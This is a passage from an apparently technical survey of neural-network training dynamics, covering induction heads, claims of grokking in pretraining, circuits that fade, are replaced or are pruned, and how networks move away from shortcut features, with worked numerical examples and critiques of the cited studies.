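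The altered model could still learn other tasks from context. The team tested both models on 34 tasks that require generating an answer rather than copying it, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. The two models had similar average accuracy, 19.5% for the altered one and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, the correct answer happened to appear among the examples. When the team prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. In this version, both models began to improve at similar times.

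The sudden change in the ordinary model therefore seems to reflect copying, and these other abilities can develop without it. The altered model still had some heads that attended to earlier matches, although several made the matching token less likely. The main comparison used one run of each model, but two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Murfet showing that, in a model with 3 million weights, changing how much particular tokens counted in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

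### Abrupt gains inside a smooth loss

Induction heads are unusual because they affect enough tokens to visibly change the total loss. Suppose each of 100 skills matters for a different 1% of tokens, and learning a skill immediately cuts the loss on its tokens from 3 to 2. If the model learns one skill every 100 steps, the total loss falls by only 0.01 each time. A plot of the total loss would seem to show a steady decline from 3 to 2 over 10,000 steps, even though the loss on each skill's tokens had a long plateau and then a sudden drop.

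Splitting the loss by example can reveal such drops, but one example may depend on several skills, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also split it by direction in weight space, the method that picked out carrying in three-digit addition. For each example, they multiplied the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved in that direction, then added a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.01, the movement lowers the example's loss by about 0.02. They used the directions in which the loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints and discarded those along which the average loss did not fall.

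They applied this to a three-layer model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group of tokens with similar curves had a simple grammatical description. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another was noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Some groups changed suddenly along a direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss alone, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

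A sudden change along one direction may not make the model suddenly better at predicting those tokens, because movement in another direction may cancel it out or the gain may be too small to notice. Along some directions, the loss on one group fell while the loss on a similar group rose. The method finds candidates for abrupt learning, but it does not identify a circuit or show that the change affected the model's abilities.

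### Measuring the complexity of single heads

Another approach is to measure how much each attention head has learned without first working out what it does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) does this in transformers with two attention layers. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which relates a model's complexity to how freely its weights can vary without changing the loss.

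Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. The local learning coefficient λ describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the limit gets tighter:

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], for very small ε

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed range has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means the weights can be set less precisely, which counts as lower complexity. The refined version varies only the weights of one head and holds the rest of the model fixed. It can also calculate the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

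The heads had similar values early in training and then diverged. Groups based on the shape of the heads' curves matched what the heads did. By the end, induction heads and heads that match brackets had low values, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high ones. Two induction heads with almost the same value on general text had different values on code. Ablation confirmed that the one with the higher value on code was more involved in predicting patterns with punctuation and special characters.

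The theory assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. The coefficient's true values are also unknown for transformers, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. According to Barez and colleagues, changes in the coefficient coincide with known stages of training, but this evidence is also retrospective.

### Claims of grokking in pretraining

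*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers compared ten checkpoints from OLMoE's pretraining, during which the model saw most of its data only once. They used 10,000 training texts and 10,000 benchmark questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

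Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped the texts by when this happened, grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, and paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. They call this "local grokking" and report no grokking across the data as a whole.

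This is not grokking in the strict sense, because the two curves measure different tasks. One is the loss on predicting the next token, and the other is accuracy on benchmark questions after some extra training on following instructions. A delay between them could simply mean that the questions are harder. A text can also count as memorised before the model has seen it, because training on similar texts may already have lowered its loss. The authors acknowledge this.

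The choice of texts and questions also affects the result. Choosing texts whose loss settles at a given checkpoint guarantees a flat loss curve from then on, and choosing questions that the model starts to answer correctly at a later checkpoint guarantees a late rise. Only the order of the two events is informative, and the team concentrated on texts that the model had fitted early, which makes finding a delay more likely.

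For each text, Li and colleagues listed the experts the model used most in each layer, then counted how many changes would turn one text's list into another's. The lists were similar at first and became more different as the model fitted individual texts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, their lists became more similar again, especially in the early layers, except in the final layer, where they became less similar. This suggests that the model kept changing how it processed these texts while its loss on them barely changed.

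The evidence that this reorganisation improved the benchmark results is weaker. The average difference between lists correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four areas. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints of one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. The team did not alter the choice of experts during training to see whether accuracy would change.

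## Circuits that disappear, shrink or are replaced

Researchers can mean any of four events when they report that a circuit dissolved during training. Telling these events apart requires measuring both what the network can do and which parts it uses.

| Event | Parts | Computation | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | may remain, unused | stops | disappears |
| Replacement | some may be reused | changes | remains on the training task |
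| Turnover | change | stays the same | remains |
| Pruning | become fewer | stays the same | remains |

During cleanup in modular addition, the generalising circuit replaces memorised answers while the training loss is nearly flat. In most other well-studied cases, the loss was still falling or nobody showed that it was flat.

### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task that could be solved in two ways. Each sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store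 the labels in its weights.

To find out which solution a network used, the team tested it on sequences that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters. Stored labels don't help on these sequences, so accuracy above 50% requires in-context learning. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while accuracy on a test that required stored labels slowly rose. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked.

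Training accuracy was 100%, but the training loss kept falling throughout the change, so this was not a plateau. The change was also from a more general solution to a narrower one, which is the opposite of grokking.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, stopped the decline for as long as training ran. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing the labels does, similar to Varma and colleagues' account of the generalising circuit. Weight decay helped when applied to the neurons or the image encoder, but not when applied to the attention layers alone. Earlier work had found stored information in the neurons, so weight decay probably helped by penalising the weights used to store the labels.

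### Competing strategies that share parts

The narrower solution also used the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a transformer with only two attention layers. Each input contained two labelled images of characters, followed by one to label. The final network had stored which label belongs to which character, but it could give the correct label only if that label appeared in the context, with either image.

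The team measured the balance between the two strategies by swapping the two labels in the context. After the swap, a network that copies from the matching image gives the swapped label, while one that uses its stored knowledge gives the original label. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance shifted from copying to stored knowledge.

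To locate the change, the researchers swapped weights between checkpoints of the same run. Giving each checkpoint the final second layer and readout hardly changed its behaviour, except very early in training. When they instead fixed the embedding and first layer at one checkpoint's values, behaviour stopped changing from that checkpoint onward. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current position. The second-layer heads kept finding a label and copying it, so the new strategy reused half of the old circuit. These swaps do not establish whether the training loss was flat during the switch.

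The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all if the network later stops using it. When the team reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning worked, the loss stayed on a long plateau. A new network learned quickly when the team copied its second layer and readout from a trained network and held them fixed. This is causal evidence about a plateau that occurs before the network fits its training data. In the moving-window and fact-learning experiments, supplying a missing part of the circuit also shortened the plateau.

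The borrowed layer had once been part of an in-context circuit, which could have made the test too easy. The team therefore repeated the test with layers from a network trained on data that in-context learning could not solve. Layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

Singh and colleagues summarise the interaction in a small model. If L₁ is the error of in-context learning and L₂ the error of the stored-label strategy, the loss is

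(L₁ + 0.1) × L₂ + 0.1 × (a penalty for having both)

In-context learning appears first because it shares some weights with the stored-label strategy and has fewer of its own to learn. Even when in-context learning is perfect, a loss of 0.1 × L₂ remains, so training keeps improving the stored-label strategy. Once that strategy is perfect, the first term of the loss is zero and the penalty removes in-context learning.

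Under the model, in-context learning should last if it can do the task as well as the strategy that competes with it. In the original task, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character. When the context included an exact copy of the final image, in-context learning persisted.

### A pronoun rule that a language model loses

A replacement can also remove an ability that the training data still support. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a language model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it preferred "she" to "he" after phrases such as "Sue cried because". In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 and was near zero by step 3,500, although the training text had not changed. The researchers found no trace of the collapse in the loss curve, but the loss was not necessarily flat, because a falling average can hide such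 a change.

They argue that a more common pattern, the general preference for "he", displaced the rule. In the two runs where they could measure it reliably, the model's average preference for "she" after girls' names turned negative within 100 steps of the start of the collapse. They also note that the model still chose "he" after "Tom cried because", but a model that always prefers "he" would do the same, so this does not show that the gender rule survived in a suppressed form. The accuracy of a probe for the name's gender, applied where the model predicts the pronoun, also fell towards chance. The information was therefore disappearing from that position, which looks more like the loss of a circuit than a stronger preference overriding an intact one.

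The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. When Li and Sreedhar changed every such "she" to "he", the rule failed in all three runs. Changing 43.7% of them, which made the two pronouns equally common after a girl's name, did not eliminate the rule in any run. Editing the data can therefore make a model lose the rule, although the full edit also trains the model on the opposite rule as well as removing evidence for the original.

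Adding evidence did not have the reverse effect. The team put sentences with other girls' names into the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories, and no run kept the rule while passing the control tests. The experiment mainly tested whether extra evidence prevents the loss, because the sentences were spread over the whole run and about two thirds came before the usual collapse. The team instead describes the result as a failure to restore a lost ability. The result also weakens their claim that the frequency of supporting evidence decides whether a rule survives, since the variety of that evidence may matter as well.

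The same rule emerged and then faded in the smaller public Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million weights or more.

### Late loss of generalisation

Networks that have grokked can lose their ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call this anti-grokking. They trained a three-layer network on a subset of the MNIST digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Held-out accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Chance accuracy for ten digits is 10%, although their abstract describes the fall as a return to chance. They also report a collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

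The collapse in the digit network differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted. Ungrokking requires weight decay and a smaller training set, but the digit network collapsed without either, and adding weight decay made the collapse milder.

Prakash and Martin looked for warning signs by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights' positions, so the shuffled matrix should resemble random noise. During the collapse, the shuffled matrices had unusually strong directions, which point to anomalies in the weights' values. This measure does not identify a circuit, so the general features could have dissolved, or they could have remained intact but masked by other terms in the output, as they are before grokking in modular addition. Perfect training accuracy also does not show whether the loss was flat.

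Two studies of language models relate forgetting to measures of whole circuits. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the connections in a concept's circuit became denser during learning and then stabilised. During forgetting, density rose briefly, fell gradually and levelled off. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes that grokking occurs when a model's circuits become more stable across the subtasks of a task, and forgetting when they become less stable. It reports supporting evidence from Llama-3.2-1B. Stability here means similarity between subtasks, so a circuit could stay the same between checkpoints and still count as unstable if it differed between two kinds of question. Neither finding establishes that the training loss was flat.

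### Different heads for the same computation

In turnover, the ability survives and only the parts that produce it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the end of training, the model with 160 million weights did this in three steps:

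1. Some heads detect which name occurs twice.
2. A second group uses this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while a further group lowers the score of the repeated one.

One attention head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role just as a head in a later layer became stronger at it. The model's performance stayed stable.

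To check whether the algorithm survived, the team ablated the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could have contributed to it. At every checkpoint they tested after the circuit formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The three steps therefore still accounted for much of the computation, although shares of this size don't rule out changes in other mechanisms.

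This stability is in task performance, not necessarily in training loss. An average score can also hide a loss of ability. The team's pronoun task included both male and female names, so an equal shift towards "he" on both would raise the score on male names and lower it on female names by the same amount. That may be why Tigges and colleagues saw no marked decline on this task in the small Pythia models, while Li and Sreedhar saw one when they scored the female names separately.

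### The same heads for a different computation

A head can also stay in use while its role changes. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. They then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much it raised the score of the correct answer.

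In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. These timings are approximate because they are based on only eight checkpoints. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, but none changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks demonstrated in the prompt kept rising throughout, so the heads did not change their role during a plateau in that ability. These scores do not show whether the training loss was flat.

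Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the fall in a head's induction score. Induction may be a stepping stone, and the head stops performing it once it has learned something more useful. Alternatively, the head may still perform induction along with other functions, and its score falls because its attention is spread more widely. They favour the stepping-stone explanation, partly because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. But some of those heads never had a high induction score, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every head. The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to test whether the later heads depend on them.

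### Neurons and frequencies that drop out

Some features disappear without ever having been important. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, searched the smallest Pythia model for neurons whose activity distinguishes German from English text and found 229 that did so accurately at some point in training. Most became accurate around checkpoint 10 and had lost this ability by checkpoint 15. Ablating them one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on the loss, though the other neurons may have compensated.

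One German neuron lasted and became more important. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Quirke and colleagues also selected three-token German sequences for which this neuron mattered. The model had learned to predict them by about checkpoint 10, and its loss on them improved only marginally afterwards. At first it could predict them without the neuron, but by the end ablating it more than doubled the loss on these sequences. The computation therefore changed considerably while the loss on this small set of tokens stayed nearly flat. No marked improvement followed, so it is unclear why the model came to depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it stops text in other languages from triggering the sequences.

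In modular addition, frequencies compete inside each neuron and the weaker ones also drop out, as in the two-layer network that He, Wang and colleagues studied. If a frequency's strength grows at a rate equal to its own square, for example, two frequencies that start at 0.11 and 0.10 reach 11 and 1 by time 9, so a 10% lead becomes elevenfold. The competition began before the network had fitted its training data. The later pruning by weight decay is consistent with a plateau after that point but does not establish that there was one. The weaker frequencies were potential parts of a circuit rather than working circuits that dissolved.

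### Pruning a circuit that already works

The clearest example of a working circuit that shrinks comes from a network that finds shortest paths. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, to carry out two steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm. At each step, the algorithm compares a point's current distance from the start with the distance through each neighbour, which is the neighbour's own distance plus the length of the connection between them, and keeps the smallest. Suppose the start is connected to B by a length of 5 and to C by a length of 1, and C is connected to B by a length of 2. The distance to B is then 5 after one step and 3 after two.

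The network had 18,240 internal connections. Training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. After about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), almost as soon as its training loss had converged, the network performed well on graphs much larger than those in its training set. The team then searched for a small circuit that could do the task alone.

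| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test error of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| End of training | 10 | 0.0545 |

The ten-connection circuit had appeared by about epoch 3,000. Before then, those ten connections did not generalise on their own, so the larger circuit included connections that the network still needed. This pruning differs from the cleanup in modular addition, where deleting everything except the general circuit improved accuracy during the plateau. In the shortest-path network, the same computation moved into fewer connections and performance barely changed.

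The training loss had levelled off when most of this happened, but the penalty was still falling, so the full quantity that training minimised was not flat. The pruning cannot have caused the network to generalise, because it came afterwards. In another version of the task, the smallest circuit appeared only at around epoch 18,000, again long after the network had begun to generalise.

### When two checkpoints have the same circuit

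Whether a circuit survived depends on what counts as the same circuit. One option is to compare parts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If a circuit uses heads A, B, C and D at one checkpoint and C, D, E and F at another, the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. Tigges and colleagues found that this kind of overlap was generally higher and steadier in larger models, but the parts could still change substantially late in training.

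Low overlap between circuits can exaggerate how much the model has changed. Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. If two heads do nearly the same job, a slight change in their importance can change which one the search includes. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the connections in GPT-2 Small's circuits for learned facts changed when the model trained on new facts. Mixing old examples into the training data reactivated parts of the earlier circuits and reduced forgetting. This suggests that those parts had not vanished, although the model could also have relearned the facts from the old examples.

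Comparing computations avoids this problem, but whether two circuits count as the same then depends on how detailed the description is. The Clock and the Pizza match if the description says only that they add numbers by placing them on a circle, but they differ in how they combine the two positions. With a broad enough description, almost any two successful circuits would count as the same.

Singh and colleagues exchanged weights between checkpoints, which tests more directly whether a part still does the same job. This works best within one training run, because separate runs can place the same function in different neurons, as happened when He and colleagues trained their shortest-path networks from four other random starts. An exchange can also fail when a part does the same job but encodes its output differently, so a successful exchange is stronger evidence than a failed one.

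To establish that a circuit dissolved during a plateau, researchers need to show that its computation stopped, because the computation can continue after it moves to different attention heads or uses fewer connections.

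## Shortcut features: whether spurious correlations are removed during a plateau

A network can stop relying on a shortcut without losing the circuit that detects it. The minority of training examples that contradict the shortcut push the network away from it, and the network can fit those examples in more than one way.

### How exceptions push against a shortcut

Suppose a network has to sort 1,000 images into two classes by shape, and colour matches the label in 950 of them. Colour alone gives 95% training accuracy, and only the other 50 images provide a training signal against using it.

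With cross-entropy, the gradient from each image on the network's scores is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. If the network uses only colour, its margin is c on each matching image and −c on each exception. The matching images push c up and the exceptions push it down, and they balance when c = log(950/50), or 2.94. The network then assigns the wrong class a probability of 5% on each of the 950 matching images and 95% on each of the 50 exceptions, so each group's total gradient has a magnitude of 47.5. The loss settles at 0.20, a plateau before fitting.

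Shape predicts the correct label for every image, so both groups pull the network towards using it, with a total strength of 95. What happens next depends on how the network fits the exceptions. In the table, a positive pull on colour means training strengthens the shortcut.

| State of the network | Pull on colour | Pull towards shape |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 0 | 95 |
| Has memorised the exceptions and has a margin of 5 on every image | +6.0 | 6.7 |
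| Has learned shape, which adds 5 to every margin | −5.3 | 6.0 |
| Has no exceptions in its data and gets a margin of 5 from colour | +6.7 | 6.7 |

Memorising the exceptions cuts the training pressure to use shape by 93% and lets the model's reliance on colour grow. This is why the memorising model in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* kept relying on its shortcut. If colour always matches the label, the model incurs no training penalty for using the shortcut.

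Once the network learns shape, training reduces its reliance on colour but does not remove it completely. When the margins are large, this reliance, c, falls only until 950 × e^−c equals 50 × e^c, at c = 1.47, half its earlier value. Weight decay would lower c further, though not to zero. The network now answers correctly even when colour and label disagree, because shape outweighs colour.

A report that a network has dropped a shortcut could therefore mean one of three things. The hidden layers may no longer encode colour. They may still encode it while the readout ignores it. Or colour may still affect the scores, but less than shape does. Test images with reversed colours cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires examining the hidden activity, for example with a probe for colour.

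Whether the training loss falls also depends on how the network fits the exceptions. If the network switches directly from colour to shape, it starts classifying the exceptions correctly, so the loss has to fall. If it has already memorised them, it could make the switch without changing the loss, but the labels would do little to cause it.

### Colour first, digit shape later

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed a decline in a network's reliance on a colour shortcut in Colored-MNIST, a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 formed one class, in which 90% of the images were red, and digits 5 to 9 formed the other, in which 90% were green. They measured reliance on each feature by comparing the network's answers on pairs of images that shared one feature but differed in the other.

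The network learned colour quickly, and digit class became dominant only later. Colour already explained more of the variation between the raw images than digit class did (25.4% compared with 16.6%). Adding random noise to the images strengthened the network's reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller training batches reduced this reliance.

In one comparison, the team trained one network on the whole dataset at every step and another on batches of 128 images. Both reached 100% training accuracy. On new images with the same colour pattern, they scored 97.1% and 98.1%. A network that used only colour would score 90%, getting the exceptions to the pattern wrong. These two networks must have got at least 71% and 81% of the exceptions right, so colour no longer decided most answers in either network. The difference between the two networks is less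 informative, because the test did not score exceptions and matching images separately.

Li and colleagues then froze a trained network and fitted two new readouts to its last hidden layer, one for digit class and one for colour, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. The digit readout used three of the 32 neurons and the colour readout used one other, so training had not erased colour. The result does not show whether the original readout ignored the colour neuron or gave it less influence.

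The training loss fell to zero over the run, but this does not show that the switch happened during a plateau. If the network had not memorised the exceptions, learning the digits would have lowered the loss.

To explain the effect of batch size, the team modelled each training image as a player that strengthens either a colour subnetwork or a digit subnetwork. The more successful choice spreads to other images. In this model, training on all the data at once favours colour, and training on random batches favours digits. But the model assumes that the two subnetworks already exist and do not overlap, so it does not explain how a network builds them.

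### Grammar replaces word order without any exceptions

If the shortcut always works on the training data, the labels cannot explain a switch away from it. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, where transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "The dog does like the ravens that can dance" becomes "Does the dog like the ravens that can dance?" A network can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, which depends only on word order, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure.

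The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark does like the ravens". The word-order rule moves "can", while the hierarchical rule correctly moves "does". Training included no questions on which the rules differ. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) notes that, for this task, they also give the same output on ordinary validation data, so accuracy there cannot show which rule a network uses.

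Murty and colleagues trained networks with two to ten layers for 300,000 steps, with ten random starts at each depth. They tested the networks on sentences for which the rules give different answers, checking whether the first word of each question was right. At the best depth, average accuracy on these sentences was below 40% when ordinary validation accuracy peaked, and it later rose to a little under 90%. On a second task, changing the tense of verbs, it rose from below 50% to a little under 80%. Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests, but they had stopped training once validation accuracy stopped improving.

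The plateau here is in validation accuracy, so the loss may still have been changing. The later test scores show that the word-order rule no longer decided most answers, but not whether the network had lost the rule or still computed it somewhere.

To look for an internal sign of the change, the team also measured how closely a tree-like computation, which combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, could approximate each network's processing of a sentence. This score rose during training at every network depth and was highest at the depth that generalised best. But even the networks that failed to generalise developed trees close to the correct grammatical ones, so tree-like processing is not enough for a network to use the hierarchical rule. The team did not intervene on this processing to test whether it contributes to generalisation.

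Something other than the question labels must favour the hierarchical rule, possibly the rest of the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the same task with questions that are always ambiguous, but the structure of other training sentences favours one rule or the other. The results vary greatly with the random start. The paper trains 80 networks per setting and describes two clusters of outcomes instead of a spread around one average. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also links unstable hierarchical generalisation to the data. A late switch to the hierarchical rule is therefore possible on this task, but more training does not guarantee it.

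### A shortcut that suppresses the core feature

A shortcut can also hinder the learning of the feature that should replace it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, which is called exclusive or (XOR). The third coordinate equals the label except in a small share λ of examples. The network can use the third coordinate directly, but each of the first two is useless without the other, as in sparse parity. Every training step uses fresh examples, so memorisation cannot help.

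The proof follows the weights through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially until the third coordinate decides the network's answers. The weights on the first two coordinates also grow, but from a much smaller starting push.
3. For most of training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly and suppress the growth of the core feature.

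The suppression has two causes. The network becomes confident about the matching examples, so they produce only small gradients for every weight. A large shortcut weight also makes it rare for the rest of a neuron's input to be close to zero, which is the only case where the first two coordinates affect whether the neuron is active.

By the time a network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, the same kind of network trained with it has accuracy approaching 100% on examples that match the shortcut and 0% on exceptions, as d grows. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare. It covers training only up to that time, so it does not rule out a later recovery.

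When exceptions are more common, the shortcut stops growing at the balance point in the colour example, where the margin is log((1 − λ)/λ). LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this case for a single idealised neuron. With the shortcut at its balance point, the core feature's weight grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

If that weight starts at 0.001, it catches up with the shortcut weight after the following times, measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate.

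| Share of exceptions | Growth rate | Time until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

For most of this time, the core feature is too small to affect the output much, so the loss should barely move. Like the plateaus near saddle points, this plateau would occur before the network fits the data, while a useful feature is growing. The calculation ignores the core feature's effect on the margins until that feature catches up, and it does not cover a whole network.

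Simulations with 100 coordinates and ten neurons support this general account. When the data contained enough exceptions, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500, while the shortcut weights grew and then shrank but did not disappear. The network split into neurons that mainly detected XOR and others that mainly detected the shortcut. In related simulations with 50 neurons, networks trained with enough exceptions eventually classified both groups perfectly, so the core feature outweighed the shortcut but did not remove it.

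### When fewer exceptions help

More exceptions speed up the switch in the idealised neuron, but Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in small transformers. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The list 3, 8, 12, 5, 1 is an exception because its sum, 29, is odd and its largest number, 12, is even.

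The networks trained on a fixed set of 16,384 lists for 15,000 passes and were tested only on exceptions. A run counted as successful if the network got all 2,048 exceptions right in at least one check.

| Training lists where the shortcut worked | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
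| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

When the shortcut worked for 90% of the lists, both kinds of network adopted it first, and their accuracy on the exceptions fell towards zero. It stayed there in the one-layer networks, but in most two-layer networks it rose to 100% after a few hundred to over 10,000 passes.

Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong shortcut helps because the network soon fits the matching lists, which leaves the exceptions as the main source of further learning. In their one-layer networks that stayed on the shortcut, the exceptions' gradient ended up 8.8 times as large as that of the matching lists. But any network stuck on this shortcut should have a ratio of 9. Exceptions are a ninth as common, so the two groups' total gradients cancel when each exception's gradient is nine times as large, as in the colour example. The two-layer networks had an average ratio of 16.8,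 but this was also measured at the end of training, so it may be a result of the switch rather than its cause.

It is also hard to explain why the two-layer networks failed at 50%, where there was no shortcut to overcome. They may have memorised the fixed training set, which the network in the XOR theorem could not do. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational. An uneven split helped in all four of their main tasks, but two layers were not always better, and in one task a one-layer network did best.

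Their attention measurements show that, in the two-layer networks at 90%, the shortcut's attention pattern weakened considerably but a preference for larger numbers remained. The average rank correlation between attention and number size fell from 0.98 early on to 0.68 by the end. The successful runs finished with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in the unsuccessful runs. An even spread over five numbers would put 20% on each.

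The shortcut could also return. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs got every exception right at some point, but 15 of those 21 later went back to near-shortcut performance. A perfect score on exceptions therefore doesn't prove that the change is permanent.

Before the switch, the networks got the exceptions in the training data wrong, so learning them would have lowered the training loss. Moving away from the shortcut would therefore end a plateau that came before the networks fit the training data, rather than be a hidden change during a plateau after fitting.

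### Retraining the last layer

A network that gives shortcut answers may still have learned the core feature. Suppose shape adds 1 to the correct class's margin, while colour adds 2 when it matches the class and subtracts 2 when it does not. The margin is 3 on matching images and −1 on exceptions, so the network gets every exception wrong. Setting the readout's weight on colour to zero would make every margin 1 and every answer correct, without changing the features.

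Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, relies on this possibility. It freezes the network's features and retrains only the last layer, using data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. This resembles the second readout that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted during grokking, except that they used the original training pairs. If those pairs contained a shortcut, the new readout could learn to use it again. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the method assumes the network has learned both features, even if it mainly uses the shortcut. Their simulations with separate groups of neurons support that assumption, and they suggest that retraining works by giving more weight to the neurons for the core feature.

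If retraining the last layer of a finished network improves its answers on exceptions to the shortcut, the core feature was already present in the hidden layers and the original last layer underused it. The shortcut also remains in the hidden layers, but the new last layer does not use it. This test does not show when the core feature formed or whether the loss was flat at the time. Finding that out would require repeating the test on checkpoints from the plateau.

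### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Retraining the readout cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers fail to pass on. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of the damage from shortcuts occurs in each part of a network. They compared training on clean data, where the shortcut does not predict the label, with training on skewed data, where it nearly always does. The shortcuts were a small digit in the corner of a photograph, the background behind a bird, and a link between gender and hair colour in portraits.

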